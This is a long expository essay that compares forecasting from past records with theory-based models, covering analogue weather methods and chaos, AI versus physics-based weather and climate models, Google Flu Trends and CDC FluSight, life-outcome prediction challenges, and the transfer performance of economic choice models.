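The simplest way to forecast from records alone is to find a past day with weather very similar to today's, called an analogue, and predict that the weather will develop as it did then. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched old weather charts for analogues in the 1960s but found none similar enough to be useful. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had seen this difficulty in the nineteenth century, when he remarked that in a world like ours "nothing ever happens twice" (quoted in Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017, *Forecasting in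 Light of Big Data*).

A longer record helps less than one might expect. Suppose D independent numbers describe the state of a system. Divide the range of each number into slices of width ε, where ε is a fraction of the whole range. A past state is a match if it falls in the same slice as today's state for all D numbers. If every slice is equally likely, the chance of a match is ε^D. The mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average time a system takes to return to a region is inversely proportional to the probability of finding it there. A record therefore needs about

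(1/ε)^D

states to contain one good match. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, use a precision of 5 percent as an example, which makes 1/ε equal to 20.

| D | States needed | Length of record, at one state a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 22 years |
| 6 | 64 million | 175,000 years |
| 20 | about 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion times the age of the universe |

D is the number of quantities that effectively vary independently. It can be much smaller than the number of quantities measured, and it need not be a whole number. In *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018) calculated D for two versions of a toy atmosphere designed by Lorenz. It was about 3.1 in the version with 21 variables and 6.6 in the version with 20, where even ten million recorded states were too few to find a match within 1 percent. For the real atmosphere,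 Gammaitoni and Vulpiani put D somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000.

Rough matches can still be useful when the large, slow movements in a system matter more than the small, fast ones. Baldovin and colleagues simulated 5 slow variables with 50 smaller, faster ones. D was about 10 for close matches but about 3 for rough ones, so forecasting only the slow variables would require a much shorter record.

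### Why tides were easier

Forecasters have predicted tides from past records since the nineteenth century. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that adding 10 or 20 regular waves gives a good prediction of the water level at a port. They worked out the size of each wave from the port's records, and Kelvin and his brother built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the adding.

Gammaitoni and Vulpiani attribute this success to the low D of tides, which is about 3 or 4. At 5 percent precision, a D of 4 requires 160,000 states, or about 18 years of hourly readings. Kelvin also knew from astronomical theory how often each wave repeats, because the waves follow the motions of the moon and the sun. He needed the records only to find each wave's size and timing.

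### A limit that no method escapes

Chaos is a separate problem, and it affects forecasts made from equations as well. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ, grows at rate λ and remains acceptable until it reaches Δ, the forecast is useful for a time of about

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days. A forecaster who starts with a 1 percent error and can tolerate 32 percent can forecast ten days ahead. Halving the starting error adds only two days, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about 20. In the real atmosphere, errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster, so better measurements extend the forecast by less. Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

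Analogues would be scarce even without chaos. Forecasting a non-chaotic system with a D of 20 from analogues would still require an impossibly long record. An analogue search can, however, forecast a chaotic system with a D of 3 for a short time.

Forecasters who had the right equations struggled at first too. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a six-hour forecast by hand from observations made on 20 May 1910, and the result was badly wrong. According to Hosni and Vulpiani, his equations were too accurate, because they also described fast waves that don't matter for the weather. Jule Charney and John von Neumann later succeeded with simpler equations that left those waves out. The excess detail was in the equations and not in the records, so the episode doesn't quite support Hosni and Vulpiani's argument that too much data can make a forecast worse. But it does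 illustrate why forecasters need to understand a system well enough to know what to ignore.

### How AI weather models get by without analogues

Several AI weather models now beat the best physics-based systems on standard measures of accuracy, and they can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. These results show that Hosni and Vulpiani were too pessimistic when they concluded that, without a theory, a purely inductive method could only search for analogues.

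GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a typical example. Its developers trained it on weather records that begin in 1979 and gave it no equations of motion. It takes the present weather on a global grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and predicts the weather six hours later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

GraphCast can forecast without a past day on which the whole atmosphere looked as it does now, because the weather in Paris six hours from now depends mostly on conditions in the surrounding region. A front approaching Paris may resemble fronts that crossed Oregon or Japan. Thirty-nine years of six-hourly records contain only about 57,000 states of the whole atmosphere, but each state has about a million grid points, which gives nearly 60 billion local examples. Many of these are almost identical to their neighbours,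 but together they still offer far more variety than 57,000 global maps.

This is probably the main reason the argument about analogues does not apply to such models. Baldovin and colleagues describe similar earlier work on simulated systems, in which several networks each learned one part of a very large chaotic system. The approach assumes that similar local conditions develop in similar ways wherever they occur. This assumption is weak compared with a theory of the atmosphere, and it resembles one that Lemos and colleagues made when they searched for Newton's law of gravity.

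In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) say that AI weather models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns. Interpolation can still work for events that are new to a region. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

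### Physics in the training data

The records also contain a good deal of physics. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To produce it, the ECMWF combined past observations with a physics-based weather model. The model filled gaps in the observations, such as unmeasured winds at some heights over the Pacific in 1979, with values consistent with the laws of motion and heat. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the output of the kind of model it competes with.

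Most AI models also need physics at the start of each forecast, because they take their picture of the present weather from data assimilation, in which a physics-based model turns scattered measurements into a complete map. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now emerging. One of them is GraphDOP, which the ECMWF introduced in 2024 and trained only on observations from satellites, weather stations and other instruments, without any reanalysis. Its developers reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead, whereas researchers commonly test models trained on reanalyses up to ten days ahead.

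GraphDOP is much better evidence than GraphCast that forecasting can do without a theory of the atmosphere. People still had to decide which instruments to build and what they should measure, so most of GraphDOP's theory is external, in Pietsch's sense.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Forecasts matter most when the weather is worse than anything people remember, which is also when one would expect interpolation to fail. Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They defined records as the most extreme temperatures and winds between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at each land location outside Antarctica. In 2020, temperatures exceeded the heat records 162,751 times, counting each grid point at each time separately.

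The AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperatures better over the year as a whole than HRES, a physics-based model. But in record heat, cold and wind, HRES made smaller errors than all the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and argue that the laws of physics have no such cap. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

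The AI models in this test were deterministic, giving a single value for each place and time. Their developers had trained them to keep the average squared error low, which encourages mild forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the old record is 41. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39, which is 3 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42, even though the forecaster knew the odds exactly. Checking only the days that broke the record would hide all the errors of a forecaster who predicts 42 every day.

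Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast with HRES in cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But they had followed the common practice of scoring the two kinds of model against different estimates of the true weather. They used ERA5 for the standard versions of the AI models and the ECMWF's operational estimate of current conditions for HRES.

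Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of the same heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES did best when the reference was the operational estimate. For record wind, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that even an ideal forecast of the average will fall further short as the selected outcomes become more extreme. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence of a cap, although they don't rule one out.

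### Forecasting the odds

Weather services usually deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a record, the estimated chance of a record is 20 percent. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, which researchers can compare directly with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues tested how well two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, forecast record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if a record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. For heat records 72 hours ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score was 24 percent lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's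 was 21 percent lower.

Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded all 50 of the physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

A simple statistical correction removed much of this weakness. Wessel and colleagues fitted it to the physics-based ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2022, where it reduced the share of completely missed records to between 9 and 16 percent. This suggests that the ensemble had missed so many records largely because its forecasts were too similar to one another and often too cool. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14 percent, but the AI models still scored better.

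The choice of reference data also affected this comparison. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimate about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the AI models at 72 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 percent better at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, so a particular town cannot yet rely on either kind of model for warnings of record heat.

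These results cover one variable, in one year, up to five days ahead. The AI models' lead on extreme heat shrank from about 30 percent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 percent at five days.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to ten days and added cold and wind, though also only for 2022. They tested four AI ensembles using a score that covers both the chance and the severity of a record. With ERA5 as the reference, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat by 18 to 34 percent at two days, but only 2 to 10 percent at ten days. On wind, three of them beat the physics-based ensemble at two days, while a small version of Google's GenCast did 29 percent worse.

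Much of the improvement in heat forecasts came from fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases where no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it is different from foreseeing unprecedented heat. The AI models' lead was even larger for heat far beyond the old records, but the sample contained only 28 such cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

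### How many false alarms is a missed heatwave worth?

Zhang has since worked with several of the statisticians who questioned this kind of comparison. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several measures to score the same forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three deterministic AI models. HRES usually did better when they counted only errors on records that occurred. At longer lead times, it did worse than all the AI models on a measure that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss.

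Their miss rates and false-alarm rates make the reason clear. For every 100 heat records, the models produced roughly these results, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead combined:

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Suppose a city opens cooling centres whenever a model forecasts record heat. HRES would catch 26 more records than Aurora, a Microsoft model, but cause 88 more false alarms. On these figures, the city should prefer HRES if a missed record does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora if it does less.

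The city could also adjust its threshold and open the centres when Aurora forecasts a temperature just below the record. Whether that would help depends on how much information the forecasts contain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing each forecast with a range of probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings in 2020. The later study found roughly equal information in all the models it tested except Pangu-Weather, which did worst. Both studies fitted the adjustment to the same data they used for the scores, so the scores measure the forecasts' potential, which a forecaster at the time might not have reached.

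The evidence now favours AI ensembles for forecasting heat a few days ahead, and it counts against the general claim that models trained on past weather can't forecast a record. It is less informative about weather that is new to the whole planet, because a record in London may resemble an ordinary summer day in Madrid, and the training data include many of those. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which an AI model forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones, so examples of similar events seem to matter. Physics World reports that the team is now testing AI ensembles in the same way as the deterministic models.

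### From next week to the next century

Chaos prevents anyone from forecasting the weather on a particular day in 2080, but it doesn't prevent forecasts of climate, which concern averages and frequencies, such as how often heavy rain will fall if the air contains twice as much carbon dioxide. The greater difficulty for a model fitted to the past is distribution shift, meaning that the future climate will differ from the one in its records. Someone planning a sea wall for 2080 also can't wait to see whether the forecast was right.

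Seasonal forecasts already have trouble with conditions outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an AI model that struggled to predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, when its values went beyond those the model was trained on.

For longer periods, researchers use climate emulators, which are fast models trained to imitate all or part of a slower physical climate model. An emulator is stable if it can run for simulated decades without small errors building up until it drifts or crashes, and accurate if it reproduces the climate it learned from. A stable and accurate emulator can still respond wrongly to a new forcing, meaning an outside influence on the climate such as extra carbon dioxide. For example, an emulator that kept producing the weather of the 1990s would be stable, and accurate for that decade, but it would not warm as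 carbon dioxide increased.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, argue that developers have made good progress on stability but have done too little to test how models respond to new conditions. They suggest using the seasons as a test, since summer differs from winter in some of the ways a warmer climate will differ from ours. To check this, they trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and air pressure. In one experiment the networks learned from the cooler season and predicted the warmer one, and in another they learned from 1979 to 1988 and predicted 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the network designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades.

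They then applied the seasonal test to networks that stand in for clouds and other small-scale processes inside a physical climate model. They trained 336 of them, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Because some seasons are harder to predict than others, they calculated

relative error = error of a network trained on another season / error of a network trained on the test season

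If a winter-trained network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the relative error is 1.5. This ratio generally rose as the training and test seasons became less alike, in every region and for every network design. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested seven designs from one benchmark, and an emulator in normal use would learn from all four seasons, so their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the underlying physics well enough to generalise goes too far. Still, a network that had learned how clouds work would not have needed training data from every season.

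### Simulated futures

Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested the response to forcing more directly in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*. Their emulators estimated monthly temperature and rainfall from carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot. They trained three of the emulators on climate-model simulations of 1850 to 2014, then tested them on 2015 to 2023 and on two simulated futures to 2100, one with deep emissions cuts and the other with heavy fossil fuel use.

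Excluding the simulated futures from training was important. Many emulators are trained on simulations that include the coming century, so a test on high emissions may only measure how well they reproduce their training data. The separation was still incomplete for one emulator, ClimaX, because its developers had already trained it on historical simulations from the same family of climate models.

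ClimaX had the smallest errors overall but was more sensitive to the change in conditions than the simpler networks. Its rainfall errors rose by as much as 8.44 percent in the simulated futures, while the emulators' temperature errors changed less. These percentages are hard to interpret because all three emulators were already poor on historical data, with errors between 0.8 and 1.1 on a measure where the best emulators typically achieve 0.2 to 0.3. They therefore had little accuracy to lose in a different climate. The results are better evidence of which variables are sensitive to a change in climate than of how much a well-trained emulator's errors would grow.

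### Keeping some of the equations

Adding physics can make an emulator less sensitive to new conditions, but it sometimes reduces accuracy in familiar ones. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the sunlight and heat that reach the ground, all trained only on June to August. A simple physical scheme with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy in other seasons but was the least accurate in June to August. Ordinary neural networks were more accurate in those months but lost more accuracy in other seasons.

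A compromise worked fairly well. The researchers trained separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each one only the inputs that physics suggests are relevant. The combined model was more accurate than the physical scheme in the training season and handled other seasons better than the ordinary networks did. It contained no physical equations, but the researchers used theory to decide which conditions to separate and which variables could affect each result. Part of this is what Pietsch calls internal theory.

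NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and their collaborators introduced in 2024, keeps much more theory. It solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. When its developers supplied the sea temperatures, it tracked the global climate over several decades, so it did well on both stability and accuracy. But they acknowledged that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues list it among the models that lost some accuracy in other climates, along with ACE2, an emulator that learns the whole atmosphere from data.

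The equations help only with the part of the response they describe. Newton's laws will still hold in warmer air, but the network learned how clouds behave from the present climate, and their behaviour is one of the largest uncertainties about future warming. Conventional climate models have a milder form of the same weakness because they also represent clouds with simplified formulas that scientists have partly adjusted to fit observations.

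Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes and simulations of other climates to the training data. A hotter world would then lie within the range of examples, so a network could interpolate rather than extrapolate. The new examples would have to come from physical models, because nobody has observed that world.

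## How well do predictions about people hold over time and in new groups?

People change their habits, and the companies that record those habits change their software, whereas the laws that govern the atmosphere stay the same. These changes in behaviour or recording, called drift, can make predictions about people fail. Predictions can also fail because the records contain too little information about the outcome, or because a method has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data. Refitting the method to recent data helps against drift, and more varied examples help with extrapolation, but neither can supply information that nobody recorded.

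### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The CDC already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of a week or two. Google wanted to estimate the same figures sooner.

Google's engineers chose the search terms by having a program compare 50 million of them with the CDC's figures and pick those whose popularity rose and fell most closely with flu. They built their model from the best 45, so nobody had to guess what people with flu search for. The engineers trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, according to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022). In a test on data from 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

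But the engineers had only 1,152 CDC figures to match against the 50 million terms, so some terms were bound to fit by chance, or because they were popular in winter. They removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball, a winter sport. When swine flu spread in the spring and summer of 2009, outside the usual flu season, the model missed it. Google then increased the number of terms in the model to about 160.

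The new model did badly too. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. The usual explanation was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought this might explain one winter but not two years of errors, and they suspected changes Google had made to its search engine. The company reported in 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published its list of search terms.

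Google could have corrected much of this drift, because an error in one week often continued into the next. For example, if the model estimated that 6 percent of visits were for flu and the CDC later reported 4 percent, dividing the next estimate by 1.5 would remove most of the error, as long as its cause had not changed. Lazer and colleagues tested a more elaborate correction that combined Google's estimates with earlier CDC figures. Its average error was 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends and 0.31 for a method that used only earlier CDC figures and the time of year. So the searches contained useful information, which is the best defence of the project. *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, a blog post, argues that public health officials gave up on such data too soon, and that the official figures also have substantial problems.

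### Copying last week's figure

Google shut the service down in 2015. Katsikopoulos and colleagues later compared all its estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, with those of a rule that needs no computer. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the latest share the CDC has reported. Its average error was 0.20 percentage points, while Google's was 0.38. The CDC revises its figures after publishing them, so the researchers repeated the test with the first published versions. The rule still had the smaller error, 0.27 points against 0.42.

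They explain this result partly by the rule's simplicity. Psychologists have found that people rely on their most recent experience when conditions change quickly, and a rule that ignores older data cannot learn patterns that no longer hold. In a reply, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle doubts that simplicity makes forecasts accurate and asks whether adaptability might instead. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results supports her. A regression that they refitted every week to the CDC's figures did about as well as the rule on the revised figures and slightly better on the first published ones, with an error of 0.24.

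The rule doesn't work in a country where nobody counts flu visits, and when cases double in a week, it gives half the true figure.

Critics of the end-of-theory view often cite Google Flu Trends. Karpatne and colleagues call it a well-known case of the dangers of using data without theory, and blame training years that did not represent later ones. They are probably right about the training years, but the rule that outperformed Google's model contains no theory of flu either. It did better because it used a new measurement every week, while Google updated its model only three times in all. This history therefore supports Bettencourt's point about fast measurement and correction much more than it supports a need for theory.

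### How forecasters predict flu now

In a project called FluSight, the CDC asks outside groups every week to forecast hospital admissions for flu, and combines their forecasts into an ensemble, so it no longer depends on any single model. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives the forecast of 11 November 2026, which uses 46 forecasts from 36 groups and covers the current week and the next two.

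Some groups still try search data. In the 2024–25 season, a Carnegie Mellon University team compared Google searches for symptoms, virus levels in wastewater and emergency department visits as additional inputs to its flu model. According to the team's own report (Delphi, 2025), emergency department visits improved the model most.

The groups use several kinds of model. A statistical or machine-learning model looks for patterns in past counts. A mechanistic model describes how the disease spreads. In the simplest version, a population of N people includes S who can still catch flu and I who are infectious, and

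new infections per day = β × S × I / N

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. As more people become immune, S falls and infections slow down. A mechanistic model can therefore predict a peak while the counts are still rising.

However, nobody can observe S or β directly at the start of a season. Modellers often have to estimate them from the same few weeks of counts that a statistical model uses, which may be why mechanistic models have no clear lead. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than the others in the earlier seasons, when groups forecast doctor visits, but not consistently in the more recent seasons of hospital forecasts. The ensemble forecast was among the best every year.

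The best individual models have worked in very different ways. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the CDC's top five for two seasons. Both lists include GLEAM, a mechanistic model that simulates how travellers carry flu between places. The 2023–24 list also includes Flusion, which combines machine learning with statistical models of past counts and includes no mechanism of infection.

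### One week, four weeks and a whole season

A small error in estimating how fast an epidemic is growing can produce a large error in the forecast within a month. Suppose hospital admissions are rising by 50 percent a week but a forecaster expects 30 percent. After one week, admissions are 15 percent higher than forecast. After four weeks, they have grown about fivefold instead of almost threefold, and are 77 percent higher than forecast.

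The hubs' results show the same decline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) compares forecasts made one to four weeks ahead with a baseline that repeats the latest count and adds a range of uncertainty, which is almost the same rule that beat Google. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble and most individual models became less accurate at longer lead times.

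Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated death forecasts from 27 models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, along with an ensemble of those models. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Deaths are easier to forecast than infections for the first few weeks, because most of the people who will die have already caught the disease. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) tested 11 models on levels of the virus in sewage over 133 weeks. The best forecasts three to four weeks ahead came from ensembles that gave every model equal weight.

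Giving more weight to models that have recently done well can slightly improve an ensemble's forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports that in 2023–24, weights based on the previous six weeks improved the national flu ensemble's score by up to 9 percent, while weights based on two weeks improved it by at most 1 percent. Recent data help an ensemble adjust to drift, but two weeks may be too short to distinguish a model's skill from luck.

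Forecasts of flu hospital admissions are least reliable when admissions change quickly, which is when hospitals most need them. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* checked how often the true number of admissions fell within each forecast's range. The true number fell within the range least often on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked.

In the 2025–26 season, forecasts again became less accurate as admissions rose, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave an ensemble forecast of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. The January report gave a range of 18,100 to 64,300 for the week ending 24 January. Even the lower end of such a forecast can help a hospital decide whether to call in more staff, but the upper end is more than three times as high.

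A newer method may do better. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, a model that fills in the rest of a flu season from the weeks observed so far, much as some programs fill in missing parts of a photograph. It would have ranked 5th of 32 models in the 2023–24 contest and 8th of 42 in the 2024–25 contest, while the CDC's ensemble ranked 8th and 20th. But Influpaint had an unfair advantage, because it used the revised counts and the other models had only the counts available at the time.

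The CDC relies on scenarios and expert judgement to forecast a whole season ahead. In August 2025 it published an expected range for the winter's combined peak of hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak fell within that range, but the individual diseases did not develop as the experts had expected. Errors for separate diseases can cancel out in a total, so the combined forecast can be accurate even if the forecast for each disease is poor.

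### Thirteen thousand facts about a child

The CDC can check a flu forecast within weeks, but someone who predicts how a nine-year-old will be doing at 15 has to wait six years.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that tested how well anyone can make such predictions. The data came from a study of American children born in large cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams then had to predict outcomes for families in the other half.

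The organisers scored 160 teams by R², where 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 means perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11 percent smaller than guessing the average would, because √(1 − 0.2) is about 0.89.

The organisers also fitted a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome, or of something close to it. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this model.

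Drift can't explain the poor results, and extrapolation is unlikely to, because the organisers chose the held-back families at random from the same study and the children were the same age. So either the variables contained too little information, or they contained enough and the teams had too few examples to find it.

The best defence of prediction is that the methods had too few examples. With almost 13,000 variables and only about 2,100 families to learn from, it is hard to tell weak but real patterns from chance ones. The same methods might have done much better with a million families.

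Data on more families would not have made every outcome predictable. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their outcomes had been hard to predict. They concluded that some of what mattered had happened after the last survey the teams could use, or was something no survey had asked about. No amount of data on a child's first nine years could show that a grandmother would fall ill when the child was 12, though it might show a slightly raised risk.

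### Records of whole countries

National registers provide the millions of cases that the Fragile Families teams lacked. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) describes life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish register data for several million people. It represents each person's jobs, income, moves and diagnoses as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words.

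The model then predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where about half had died, it was right about 78 percent of the time, roughly 11 percent better than the best rival method.

Most people of that age don't die within four years, so this result is less impressive than it sounds beside the Fragile Families results. Suppose 15 out of 1,000 do die, and the model correctly classifies 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who live. It will flag about 12 people who die and 217 who don't, so only about 1 in 20 of the people it flags will die. That is far from predicting individual deaths, but it could still be useful for choosing whom to invite for a health check.

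The Danish results also don't show that the Fragile Families teams would have predicted well with more data. Death depends heavily on age and illness, which registers record well, but a teenager's grades may depend on friends, teachers and effort, which registers mostly don't record. The rival methods also learned from Danish records, so the 11 percent measures the benefit of a better method, not of more data.

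A fairer test would compare predictions of the same outcome from different amounts and kinds of data. PreFer, a Dutch challenge held in 2024, was designed to allow this. Teams used data up to 2020 to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some of the data came from a survey that asked a few thousand people whether they wanted children. The rest came from registers that covered the whole population but lacked this information. Comparing predictions from the two sources can show whether millions of extra cases make up for not knowing people's plans.

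Large sets of records contain some patterns that social scientists had missed. Liang notes that machine-learning models can now predict a person's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models. But models that are more accurate on average can still make large errors for individuals, and so far the evidence from registers shows only modest improvements in predicting people's lives.

### What is a gamble worth to you?

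Economists have tested more directly whether a theory helps when a prediction has to work for a new group. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) used experiments in which people stated the sure amount of money they would consider as good as a gamble. For an even chance of $10 or nothing, for example, someone might say $3. The paper used 44 sets of such answers from 14 earlier papers. Each set came from a different group of people and contained between 72 and 8,906 answers.

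They compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods. The theories were expected utility, with one adjustable number, and a version of prospect theory, with four. The main machine-learning method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The other was kernel regression, which gives more weight to gambles similar to the one being predicted.

When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same pool, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The lead was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 percent larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21 percent larger.

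The researchers then fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another. They call the resulting error the transfer error. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they also calculated

normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself

A value of 1 means the method did as well in the new pool as the best method fitted directly to it, and a value of 2 means its error was twice as large.

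With 44 pools, there are 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing. Across all of them, prospect theory's error was 1.02 times the best achievable at the 5th percentile and 2.62 times at the 95th. The random forest's error was also 1.02 times the best achievable at the 5th percentile, but 6.42 times at the 95th.

### New people or new gambles?

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest had learned quirks of one group that other groups did not share. They used 30 pools from a single study carried out in 30 countries. Participants in 29 of the pools had valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the other pool had valued 23 of them, so the people differed but the gambles were almost identical. The range of transfer errors was practically the same for the theories and the machine-learning methods, which counts against that explanation. A difference between countries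 in how people feel about risk hurts every method equally, because none of them has seen the new people's answers.

Extrapolation to new gambles was therefore the main problem. The following example, adapted from the paper, shows why. Suppose one answer is all the data there is, and it values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree that has seen nothing else predicts $3 for every gamble. If z dollars are worth zᵃ to a person, expected utility requires

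3ᵃ = 0.5 × 10ᵃ

which gives a ≈ 0.58. Now take a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. The tree still predicts $3, which is absurd because the gamble never pays less than $10. Expected utility predicts about $10.87. If people actually say $11, the theory is off by 13 cents and the tree by $8.

Prospect theory does well here because it specifies how different gambles are related, not because it rules out a lot of behaviour. For gambles with two prizes, it scores only 0.28 on a measure of restrictiveness that Liang reports. A score of 0 means that a model can fit any pattern, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline.

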